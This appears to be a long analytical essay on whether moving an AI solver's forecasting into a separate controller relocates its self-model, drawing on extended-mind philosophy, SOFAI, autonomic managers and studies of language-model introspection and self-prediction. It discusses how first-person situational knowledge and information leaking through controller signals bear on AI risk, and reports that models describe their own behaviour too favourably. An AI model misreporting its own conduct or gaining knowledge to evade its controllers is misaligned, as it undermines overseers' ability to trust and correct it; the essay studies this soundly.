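In Hay and colleagues' formula, the controller uses its solver model to predict the result of each computation. A performance model is enough if the controller decides only how long to search. If it can also redirect the search, a process model helps it choose between, say, swapping two shifts and rotating three. Minsky expected any advanced problem solver to need a special model of its own problem-solving, because it would have to break problems into parts and divide its effort and resources among them. Time is one of these resources, but the controller needs to know only how many seconds remain until the noon deadline, not who set it.

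Value-of-computation control therefore requires a performance model and sometimes a process model. If the solver and controller count as one system, such a model satisfies aboutness, and it also satisfies the weaker form of causal connection if somebody maintains it. Premise 3 is then true by a standard close to Maes's. It is false by Perry's and Lewis's standard, because a controller can steer its solver without representing the solver as itself.

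A controller represents stopping and continuing as things it can do, and Byrnes would probably have called it self-aware for that reason, as he did robots trained by reinforcement learning. But these actions only make a search longer or shorter, and the controller can value them without representing itself as a program in a hospital. This would change if it could also ask the head nurse for a later deadline. To value that option, the controller would have to predict how she would respond to a request from the roster program, and know that it could send that request itself. It would then need a description of the program in the hospital and a link from that description to its own actions, which together amount to first-person knowledge.

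## Whether solver and controller count as one system

The ward's performance profile is a self-model only if the controller that stores it and the solver it describes form one system. The ward has practical reasons to treat them as one, since they work on the same roster, a fault in either can spoil it, and each influences what the other does next.

However, a taxi dispatcher and a driver also share a task and guide each other, and few people would call the dispatcher's knowledge of the driver self-knowledge. Philosophers have debated a similar question about people and their tools.

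### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that a mind can extend beyond the body. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, where players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Under Clark and Chalmers' parity principle, a process that would count as part of thinking inside the head also counts when it happens outside. They call the person and the tool a coupled system. Both actively shape the behaviour, and taking away the tool lowers performance, as removing part of the brain would.

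In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street, while Inga walks there from memory. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can easily access the information, and trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down, though they are unsure whether a belief requires this. They conclude that Otto himself is a coupling of a body and a notebook.

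The same reasoning supports premise 2 of the relocation argument. Suppose engineers put the stopping rule and the profile inside the search program. Anyone would call the result one program. If the engineers then move the rule and the profile, unchanged, to a second server, the parity principle implies that the two programs still form one system. The controller reads the profile before every decision and uses it without checking it, much as Otto uses his notebook. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin of Otto who walks to 51st Street because his notebook has the wrong address. Similarly, two identical solvers would stop at different times if their controllers had different profiles.

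But Otto reads his notebook, whereas the solver never reads the profile and just stops when the controller orders it to. Under the parity principle, the profile therefore belongs to the composite system, and there is no reason to attribute it to the solver.

The main objection comes from Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which means inferring that a thing is part of somebody's thinking from its close interaction with the thinker. They joke that, by this reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because a mathematician is using it. Nerve cells interact closely with the muscles they control but are not part of them.

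This objection weakens premise 3 more than premise 2. The relocation argument requires only that the controller and solver both be parts of something larger, as a nerve and a muscle are both parts of an arm; the controller needn't be part of the solver. Premise 3 then moves from a model in one part to a self-model of the whole. Even if a nerve carried detailed information about its muscle, it would be odd to conclude that the arm had a model of itself.

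Adams and Aizawa think that the nature of a process determines whether it is cognitive. They require a cognitive process to involve at least some content that doesn't come from social convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would, but a thought about a tree needs no such agreement. The profile fails this test because the figure 0.80 refers to roster quality only by virtue of the label engineers gave the column. The profile would also fail if it were inside the solver, so we can't use the test to decide where to draw the boundary. The profile can still meet Minsky's definition, since a table with conventional labels can be used to answer questions about the solver.

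Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they hold that cognition spreads across a coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its states mean. The ward's installation probably fails this condition too, because the engineers have to notice and correct any errors in the profile.

### The man in the Chinese room

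A whole can also seem to have an ability that none of its parts has. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese and receive good answers, but he doesn't understand Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the systems reply, which holds that the man is only part of a system that includes the instructions and the symbols, and that the whole system understands.

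Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

If the systems reply is right, the ward's installation could have knowledge that the solver lacks. But in the Chinese room, no part understands Chinese, so only the whole could. In the roster system, the controller already has the profile, so we can explain why the search stopped without attributing the profile to anything larger. The systems reply would matter more if the solver held the record of past scores, the controller held the record of past running times, and only the composite could forecast how much another second of search would gain.

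Searle's answer bears on the opposite case, where engineers merge both programs into one. Merging them changes where the profile is stored, but the search routine still couldn't use the profile unless somebody wrote code to let it. To determine what information each process has, we have to check what it can read.

### Four ways to stop the search

The roster solver can have very different controllers:

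- A timer stops every search after three seconds.
- A clerk with a stopwatch watches the score and stops the search when further waiting no longer seems worthwhile.
- A small neural network, trained on earlier searches, reads the score and decides when to stop.
- A single large neural network does both jobs. In one call, its instruction is to improve the roster. In the next, it receives a log of the search and an instruction to decide whether to continue.

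The clerk is the most awkward case for the relocation argument. After a few months, she can forecast the search about as well as the profile does. She also monitors and controls the solver, and the ward would not get its roster on time without her. If she and the solver form one system, premise 3 makes her knowledge of the solver that system's self-model. By the same reasoning, a cook and the pan of milk she watches would have a self-model, as would an operator and a lathe whose behaviour he has learned, and every supervised machine would be part of a self-modelling system.

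A defender of the argument could accept this. Clark and Chalmers allow that a waiter might hold some of a regular customer's beliefs about favourite meals, if the customer trusts him, relies on him and can easily ask him. An experienced clerk might meet the same conditions during her shift. But under the fourth premise, the danger of a self-model comes from the whole system having it. If the clerk is part of that system, ordinary human supervision would be a source of that danger. The defender would do better to find a boundary that excludes her.

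But her knowledge isn't always essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Alan Turing's "paper machine" of 1948, a set of written instructions that lets a person play chess without knowing the game. A new clerk could likewise follow a printed profile without knowing what the machine produces. The profile would contain the solver model, and the clerk would only carry out the controller's calculations. If the ward replaced the clerk with a program that followed the same profile, the solver would receive the same orders.

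### Looking for a narrower boundary

The defender needs a boundary that includes the small learned controller but excludes the experienced clerk. Four criteria seem relevant:

| Controller | Trained with the solver? | Same objective? | What passes between them | Can each be replaced alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | No | It has none | A stop signal | Yes |
| Clerk | No | Partly | Scores and a stop signal | Yes |
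| Small network | It learns from the solver's runs | Nearly | Scores and a stop signal | Yes, perhaps with some loss |
| Same large network | Yes | Depends on the instructions | The log, plus shared weights | No |

Requiring common training excludes the clerk, but it may also exclude the small network, since a controller like MetaCtrl's learns while its solver stays frozen. Common training also isn't enough to make one system, since two copies of a model share all their training even if they run in different hospitals and never communicate.

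A common objective is hard to define precisely enough to settle whether the solver and controller are one system. The solver's objective is to improve the roster, while the controller's is to balance improvement against delay, so they are separate systems if their objectives must match exactly. A looser standard, that both serve the ward, would make the clerk part of the system too.

Modules can exchange more or less information. A roster for 30 nurses over 30 days, with three possible shifts and a day off, takes 1,800 bits to record. A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places takes fewer than 7, so a controller that receives only the score has very little information about the solver's current work. Clark and Chalmers consider Lucy, whose memory has only a slow, low-grade link to the rest of her mind. They argue that she still believes what she remembers as long as she can retrieve it.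 A narrow channel limits the controller's information about the current search, but it doesn't prove that the solver and controller are separate systems.

The replaceability criterion gives the clearest answers, and they count against premise 2. Wen and colleagues changed MetaCtrl's solver and kept its controller. IBM researchers promote an architecture called SOFAI partly because it allows the reverse. Brodsky's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?* reports that an organisation whose guidelines change needs to update only the evaluators that check the answers, not the solvers. By this criterion, only the large network that both solves and controls is clearly one system.

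The defender can object that a car is one system even though a garage can replace its engine. Clark and Chalmers similarly argue that if people could plug a memory module into their brains, its work would be as much a part of their thinking while it was plugged in as if it had always been there.

A fifth possibility is to count whatever people copy and deploy together as one system, which comes closer to what the defender wants. If the hospital copies its installation to another ward, the small network goes with it, while the clerk's experience and the engineers' knowledge stay behind. But this boundary depends on how the programs are packaged. If the hospital instead rented the controller from another firm, there would be two systems, even though the same programs would exchange the same signals and the solver would behave exactly as before.

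Premise 2 is therefore true by a reasonable convention when the programs come as a unit. That convention is enough to call the profile a self-model in the modest sense that the system has a model of one of its own parts. It gives little support to an argument about danger, because a new rental contract could change whether the programs count as one system without changing what either program can do.

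### SOFAI's "model of self"

Published designs don't always put the self-model in the controller. SOFAI, short for "Slow and Fast AI", is a useful test because its design explicitly includes a "model of self". *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell et al., 2021) describes a fast solver that answers from past experience, a slow solver that reasons about the problem, and a metacognitive module that acts as controller. The fast solver always goes first, and the controller then accepts its answer or activates the slow solver.

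The model of self records:

- the solvers' past decisions on particular tasks, and the rewards those decisions earned;
- the time and memory the solvers used;
- the time and memory now available to the system;
- the expected reward for solving a task;
- the time and memory the controller has used in the past.

Most of this is a performance model of the solvers. Unlike the ward's profile, the last item also describes the controller. None of the items records who built the system, where it runs or who can switch it off. Information about the environment and about other agents goes into two separate models.

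In SOFAI, however, the model of self isn't outside the solver, because the fast solver draws its past experience from it. Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues tested the design in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), using a 9 × 9 grid where the system had to reach a goal while avoiding penalties. The model of self contained past routes, with their moves, rewards, lengths and times. The fast solver used these records to choose the next move, and the controller used them to decide whether to trust that move.

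If the controller's quick first check raised doubts and the slow solver had a long enough record, the controller estimated how much more reward the slow solver would earn. It divided this gain by the share of the remaining time that the slow solver would need, and compared the result with a threshold. In the experiments the threshold was zero, so any expected gain was enough as long as there was time. The records of running time therefore affected the decision only when little time was left.

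At first the slow solver made most of the moves. After about 450 of the 1,000 routes, the fast solver was making more moves than the slow one. It had learned from routes that the slow solver had largely built. When the fast solver worked alone, it had no such routes to learn from and produced much longer and worse ones. The model of self therefore helped the system solve the problem as well as control the solvers, and the fast solver would have done worse without it.

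In *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (2025), Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues added a reflection phase. Between tasks, the controller solves some earlier problems again using only the slow solver and compares the results with the whole system's. It reduces the comparison to a single number, which changes how readily it calls the slow solver in future. This number is a very small model of how well the controller's own choices have worked. With one version of the fast solver, the system averaged about 70 milliseconds per route, compared with 236 for the slow solver alone. Its average penalty was also lower (121 points against 208), though results varied widely between routes.

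SOFAI's designers assume premise 2 when they describe the system. *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023), which applies the architecture to planning problems, aims for a system that monitors and controls "its own cognitive activities", where "its own" covers both the solvers and the controller.

### Managers that keep the model outside

Designers of self-managing computer systems separated the controller more sharply from what it controls. In 2001, IBM warned that large installations were becoming too complex for people to maintain, and it proposed autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) describes the basic unit as an ordinary resource, such as a database or a printer, together with a manager that "controls and represents" it. The manager repeatedly monitors the resource,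 analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it, and it holds the knowledge for all four steps itself.

The database needs no such knowledge and can be nearly the same one a company would run without a manager, with some adaptations for monitoring and control. Kephart and Chess nevertheless call the arrangement self-management, because they count the database and manager together as the "self". They expected the line between the two to eventually become "merely conceptual" or disappear. If that happened, engineers could no longer remove the model by removing the manager.

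*Rainbow* (Garlan, Cheng and colleagues, 2004) gives a more detailed example of an outside model. The framework it describes, from Carnegie Mellon University, keeps a map of the running system's components, the connections between them and selected measurements. For a web service, the map includes the load on each group of servers, the bandwidth of each connection and the response time for each client. If a client waits too long, the framework checks whether its server group is overloaded and, if so, adds a server. Otherwise it checks the connection and moves the client to a better group if bandwidth is too low.

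This is a process model because it represents the system's parts in enough detail to choose between repairs. It also includes a little third-person description, because a translation layer can match entries on the map to machines' network addresses. In the web example, the component types are clients, servers, server groups and links, but not Rainbow itself. Garlan and colleagues note that this external approach can work even on old systems whose source code is unavailable. Such a system could run under Rainbow's control without any information about Rainbow, which makes this a much better example of an outside model than SOFAI.

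A manager can also manage itself. In *From Autonomic to Self-Self Behaviors*, Bouchenak, Boyer and colleagues (2011) extended their manager, JADE, to manage itself in the same way as it manages other systems, which they called "self-self" behaviour. JADE works from a description of a system's architecture, so when it manages itself, that description includes JADE. Premise 3 then needs no convention about boundaries, because the manager is using a model of itself.

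### Where the self-model is in each arrangement

With the timer, the running system has only a fixed stopping time and no model of the solver, so the self-model has not moved to the controller.

The clerk's model of the solver is in her memory. It may be a good process model, and she probably also knows who owns the server and when it will shut down. If the system is defined as what people deploy, all of this is outside it, so the machine has a knowledgeable supervisor and no self-model. But for a clerk who follows a printed profile, the deployed system includes a performance model if the hospital supplies the printout with the software.

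The small network is the arrangement that fits the relocation argument. If the hospital deploys the network and the solver as a unit, the self-model has moved from the solver to the controller, where it is a partial performance model covering one trade-off. A network that also redirects the search, as MetaCtrl's controller does, may have learned some of a process model. Neither kind of model requires first-person knowledge.

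When one large network serves as both solver and controller, the self-model hasn't moved. The weights that carry out the network's searches also hold whatever it can predict about them. The second instruction may change which information the network uses, but it removes nothing from the weights. The self-model's grade depends on what the network learned in training. It could be a performance model or extend to first-person knowledge, and calling the network twice would not lower its grade.

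## How well an outside model replaces the solver's own

If the hospital leaves all forecasting to a separate controller, it may lose information that only the solver has. Suppose the roster solver keeps a list of untried swaps. When the list is nearly empty, the search is about to stall, but a controller that reads only the score will detect this late. A system has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. The more privileged access a solver has, the more engineers lose by moving its forecasting to an outside controller, and if it has little, they lose almost nothing.

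Most experiments on this question use language models, because researchers can train one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced the design that most later work follows. They asked a model to predict a property of its answer to a prompt, such as the answer's second character or whether it would favour gaining wealth. The model had to make this prediction without written reasoning, and the researchers then ran the prompt to check it. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, so that it had the same evidence without access to the first model's internal workings.

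On datasets absent from the training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, the advantage of self-prediction can't be due to one model being more capable. More examples hardly improved the outside model's accuracy, which levelled off at about 35% after 10,000.

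Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another model to change its behaviour. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This suggests that the predictions were not based only on facts about itself from its earlier training.

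The advantage held only for a narrow range of questions, though. On questions about long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They also failed to predict the length of their own responses, which is close to what a controller of reasoning time needs to forecast. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama itself at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", with 76.5% accuracy to Llama's 74.5%.

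### Prediction by self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its answer by internally computing it. Given a sentence that begins "Near the summits of Mount", its earlier layers might produce "Fuji", and its later layers might then pick out the second letter, "u". This would explain why the method fails on long responses, since a model can't compose a whole story internally before writing its first word.

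A system can forecast its own performance by running itself, without containing a description of itself. The roster solver could "predict" its score after three seconds by searching for three seconds and reporting the result. An outsider without the program might never match that forecast, even though the solver would contain no performance profile. The forecast would take as much computation as the search itself, as would the complete solver model that Christopher Lin and colleagues considered.

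Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, distinguish privileged access from second-order computation, in which a system represents something about its own representations, such as "I got this answer by guessing". Self-simulation provides privileged access without second-order computation. Accurate reports can't show whether second-order computation has taken place. They point out that a program could reliably print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal signal passed a threshold, without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

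Some apparent self-knowledge does not involve privileged access. In some experiments, a model learns to predict labels that researchers have calculated from its hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers pass along. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict such labels from the input alone as well as the model did. When they redefined the labels so that the meaning of the input no longer helped, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

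Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by adding the pattern for a concept to a model's hidden states while leaving the input unchanged. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues object that a model could notice only that its state was unusual. They tested four open-weight models and included trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. In these trials, the models often reported that their hidden states had been tampered with.

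### Forecasting whether an answer is correct

A controller has to estimate whether the solver is likely to succeed, and seldom has to predict details such as the second character of an answer. The evidence that the solver has privileged access to itself is weaker for predicting success than for predicting such details.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and an outside model, Qwen2.5-72B, to forecast from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama's forecasts about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's were right 78.2% of the time. The comparison is less informative than it looks because always predicting success would have been about as accurate, given that Llama answered about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly.

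Their other results are stronger evidence. When the forecasters could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' correctness, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers. Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the combined records of eight models to produce what they called a generalized correctness model. On average, it was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than eight separate forecasters that had each learned from one model's record. It forecast the original Qwen3-8B's correctness with 83.4% accuracy, against 81.4% for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record. It trained on far more examples than that version, but most of them concerned other models.

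This knowledge transferred well to new models. For Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, the general forecaster was right 80.0% of the time, compared with 78.7% for a forecaster trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. The knowledge transferred less well from MMLU to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The forecaster was right 82.8% of the time there, compared with 84.4% for one trained on TriviaQA, and its probabilities were much less reliable until Xiao and colleagues recalibrated them with 5% of the new data. If rostering is similar, records of other solvers scheduling the same kind of ward may be more useful to the controller than records of its own solver doing a different task.

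The forecaster learned something about individual models. In a version given only the question, the chosen option and the answering model's name, removing the name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. It was still more accurate than a forecaster trained on a single model's record, which reached 74.5%. Most of what the general forecaster learned therefore seems to be about questions and answers, and a smaller part about which model was answering.

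### What agreement between models can hide

An outside forecaster can predict a solver's success well, even when the solver has private information, if different solvers tend to succeed on the same problems. Suppose two roster solvers both succeed or both fail on 80% of wards. Someone who knew exactly when the first would succeed, and nothing specific about the second, could forecast the second with 80% accuracy by assuming the same result.

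Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found roughly 80% agreement between language models on factual questions and 75% in mathematics. To see what this agreement might hide, they used probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden state at the end of a question and forecast whether a target model would answer correctly. A self-probe read the target's own hidden state, while an external probe read that of a different model given the same question. The target models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

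Across all questions, self-probes had no consistent advantage. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that just one of the two models had answered correctly. On factual questions, the self-probes had an advantage of about 5%, which was statistically significant for all three models on all three datasets. In mathematics they still had none. The factual advantage grew towards the later layers, which fits the idea that a model retrieves a memory as it processes the question. It is hard to tell from outside whether a model has stored a given fact, but any capable reader may be able to see how difficult a mathematical problem is.

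The 5% overstates what a system would normally lose by using an outside forecaster. The two models always had opposite results on these selected questions, so any sign that the outside model would succeed pointed to the wrong forecast for the target. Such questions are a minority in ordinary use. A roster search is also more like mathematics than recalling facts, so the ward would probably lose little. But on unusual wards where the solver does much better or worse than others, its own state could be the best guide.

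### Explanations, edited prompts and records

Studies that ask models to explain themselves disagree about privileged access. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had models make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted the decision for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score was the share of the predictors' possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

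(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had made the same decision. In all five families tested, the model's own explanation was more useful, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The difference was largest for GPT-5 models, whose own explanations scored 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for those from outside models. Even for GPT-5 models, an outside model that saw only the case and the decision provided almost nine-tenths of the benefit.

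Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no such advantage. Their system looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. For both models, the outsider predicted as well as the model itself.

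Self-simulation could explain much of the disagreement. The models in Mayne and colleagues' study made yes-or-no decisions, which a model can perhaps compute internally for a nearby case. Predicting how a changed prompt would affect a response of several paragraphs would require far more simulation than a model can do before it starts writing.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict something broader, namely how often they would behave in a certain way. One task was to estimate, subject by subject, how often the model would give up a correct answer when a user pushed back. Across nine such evaluations and twelve models, they measured the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship:

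| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer, given its own past record | 0.19 |
| A separate model's answer, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
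| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Models therefore predicted how AI systems behave with some accuracy, but were poor at predicting how their own behaviour differed from that of other systems. Their descriptions of themselves were also too favourable. On tasks where a high rate was harmful, they estimated rates for themselves that were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than their estimates for AI agents in general. The strongest models Blandfort and Pawar tested were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

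Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report a property of a single answer because the property exists in the computation that produces the answer. A rate across many situations is not present in any single computation. A performance profile is this kind of rate, since each figure in it averages many runs, so the roster solver has no obvious internal source for its profile. It could keep records of its past searches, but a separate controller could keep the same records and learn just as much from them.

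### How well solvers ration their own effort

Accurate self-knowledge is of little use to a solver that doesn't act on it. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each model saw every question and its point value at the start, had one token limit for the exam, and could work in any order. A good strategy would favour questions that offer many points for little work, as in the knapsack problem behind Conitzer and Sandholm's proof.

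The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared and put less effort into later ones. The correlation between a question's position and the effort it received was −0.17 in exams with 5 questions and −0.48 in exams with 20. The correlation between effort and points never exceeded 0.11. Harder questions received more tokens, but this relationship weakened as the exams got longer, which suggests that the models continued with whatever they had started rather than planning for difficulty. In 20-question exams, the five smaller models worked seriously on only 40% of the questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a larger model, did so on 23%.

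When asked to plan their effort, the models spread it over more questions but did not direct it to the more valuable ones. Zhao and colleagues' ROI-Reasoning shows that training can improve how models ration effort, so the failure is probably not permanent. Without such training, however, an outside controller does not have to be very good to improve on the solver's own control.

The failure may come more from not using information than from lacking it. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models for their confidence before and after solving a problem. Higher confidence was associated with more correct answers but had no consistent relationship with how long the models reasoned.

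Cao and colleagues then gave the decision to an outside controller, a small classifier fitted to each solver on 100 practice problems. Based on the two confidence figures, it either accepted the answer or triggered another attempt. If there were several attempts, a separate step chose among them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the solver, accuracy on 1,859 problems rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Making four attempts at every problem and choosing the best reached only 53.7% and cost almost twice as much, so the gain did not come just from trying more often.

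In this design, control is outside the solver but much of the monitoring is still inside it. The classifier contains only a rule for interpreting two numbers, which depend on the solver's ability to estimate its own chances. Cao and colleagues found these estimates useful for deciding which problems needed more work. The estimates varied too little between attempts at the same problem to help choose among them, so the researchers hid them from the step that chose the final answer.

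### What MetaCtrl learned

MetaCtrl's controller decides whether the solver should continue, be briefer or conclude, using only the problem, the written reasoning and its own earlier interventions. It does not prompt the solver to assess itself. Wen and colleagues used a reward of 1 for a correct solution, plus up to 0.5 for being shorter than other correct solutions, and −1 for a wrong solution.

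Suppose the controller guides four attempts at one problem. Three are correct, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and one is wrong after 500. Their rewards are 1.5, 1.25, 1 and −1, which average about 0.69. Training makes the controller more likely to repeat the choices it made in attempts that beat the average and less likely to repeat those it made in the others, so it reinforces even the longest correct attempt and discourages the short wrong one. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the solver alone reached 85.2% accuracy, and the controller with the normal bonus for brevity raised this to 88.0%. When Wen and colleagues doubled the bonus, accuracy fell to 82.0%.

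The controller learned, in large part, when not to intervene in the solver's reasoning. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, it chose "continue" 0.6% of the time before training and 77.2% after. It intervened more on easy problems, where it was three times as likely to end the reasoning.

The controller had practised only with DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoner. These are its average results with that solver and three others on four benchmarks in mathematics and science:

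| Solver | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MetaCtrl | Reduction in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B (used in training) | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek 32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 53.7% |

With the 32-billion-parameter solver, the controller made the reasoning much shorter but had no clear effect on accuracy. Accuracy rose slightly on three of the four benchmarks and fell by 3.3 percentage points on the other, AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so that fall is a difference of one problem.

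### One solver or reasoning in general

MetaCtrl's controller also succeeded with solvers other than the 7-billion-parameter one. This suggests that it mainly learned signs of progress and waste that many reasoners share, such as checking a finished result again, rather than the peculiarities of one solver. The pattern of gains supports this. On the three benchmarks that both solvers faced, Qwen3-14B gained more than DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, even though the DeepSeek model was less accurate on its own and so had more room to improve. Qwen3-14B wrote twice as much as the DeepSeek model on MATH-500, and a controller that recognises waste would be most useful to a solver that produces a lot of it.

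General knowledge of reasoning was not enough, however. Wen and colleagues also tried five large general-purpose models as controllers of the 7-billion-parameter solver, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from the 85.2% it reached alone to between 71.4% and 84.6%. MetaCtrl's controller must have learned something from practice that these models lacked, and some of this could be specific to the solver it practised on. The four solvers in the table are also related, since the DeepSeek pair are Qwen models trained on the output of a larger DeepSeek model, although Wen and colleagues report transfer to other families too. A more direct test would be to train a second controller with the 32-billion-parameter solver. If it controlled that solver no better than the original controller did, knowledge of the individual solver would matter little.

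The first premise of the relocation argument is that good control requires a model of the solver. MetaCtrl's controller probably has general knowledge of solvers, which it applies to a particular solver only by reading that solver's reasoning. It also learned a single trade-off between accuracy and length, and the theorems on models in controllers do not require a full model in that case. By Minsky's definition, the general knowledge and the reasoning together are still a model of the current solver, because the controller can use them to estimate whether more reasoning will help. But almost none of the controller's stored knowledge would distinguish this solver from another.

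### Reading text and reading hidden states

An outside forecaster that reads only text stores what it has learned about solvers in its own weights, so it keeps that knowledge if engineers replace the solver. The results with Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-14B show that the knowledge can remain useful.

Probes divide the information differently between controller and solver. Ashuach and colleagues' main probes multiply the numbers in a hidden state by learned weights and add up the results to obtain a probability. The weights determine where the probe looks for signs of success, but to detect whether the solver has stored a particular fact, the probe also needs the solver's hidden state for the question at hand. An external probe therefore reads this information from outside, but the information itself stays in the solver, even if the probe runs on a separate server.

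A probe also depends on the format of one solver's hidden states. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measured how much this matters by training models to describe what patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B represent. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 when describing its own patterns, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9. The larger model's score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first fitted a translation from the small model's hidden states to its own. Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, scored 77.0 without a translation. Part of what looks like privileged access may therefore come from sharing an internal format, which another model can also have or partly learn.

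Reading a model's hidden states doesn't always help an outside model predict its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for interpreting a model's hidden states and asked it to predict the effects of edited prompts. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than from the conversation alone. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely showed whether one caused the other.

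Removing a controller that reads the solver's text also removes whatever the controller had learned about solvers, whereas removing a probe leaves the signs of likely success in the solver's hidden states. Those signs alone are not a self-model, because the solver may not use them to estimate its chances. But Cao and colleagues' solvers could report their own chances when asked, so a solver may be able to use such information even when its designers intended only the probe to read it.

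## Whether a controlled solver stays ignorant of itself

Even if a separate module does all the forecasting, the solver stays ignorant of itself only if information about its own position doesn't reach it another way. Facts about the server, the controller or the hospital's staff could reach it through the controller's signals, memory of earlier runs, or data that its own results have changed. A solver built from a language model may contain such facts before its first run, because its training text described AI systems.

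### What the controller's signals reveal

The least informative controller can only halt the solver. Suppose the ward's controller checks the search at 20 points and each time either stops it or does nothing. A solver that is still running has received no message. It could infer only that the controller has not stopped it, and only if it had some idea that a controller exists. An order to stop ends the search before the solver can use the information.

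A controller with more possible messages can reveal more. MetaCtrl's controller, for instance, chooses among four actions at the solver's paragraph breaks. At 20 such checkpoints it could produce 4²⁰ different sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. Picking out one of them takes

20 × log₂ 4 = 40 bits

which is enough for five characters of text at 8 bits each. The controller passes on less if it favours one action. On the hardest problems, the trained controller chose "continue" 77.2% of the time, and at that rate 20 choices carry at most about 23 bits on average.

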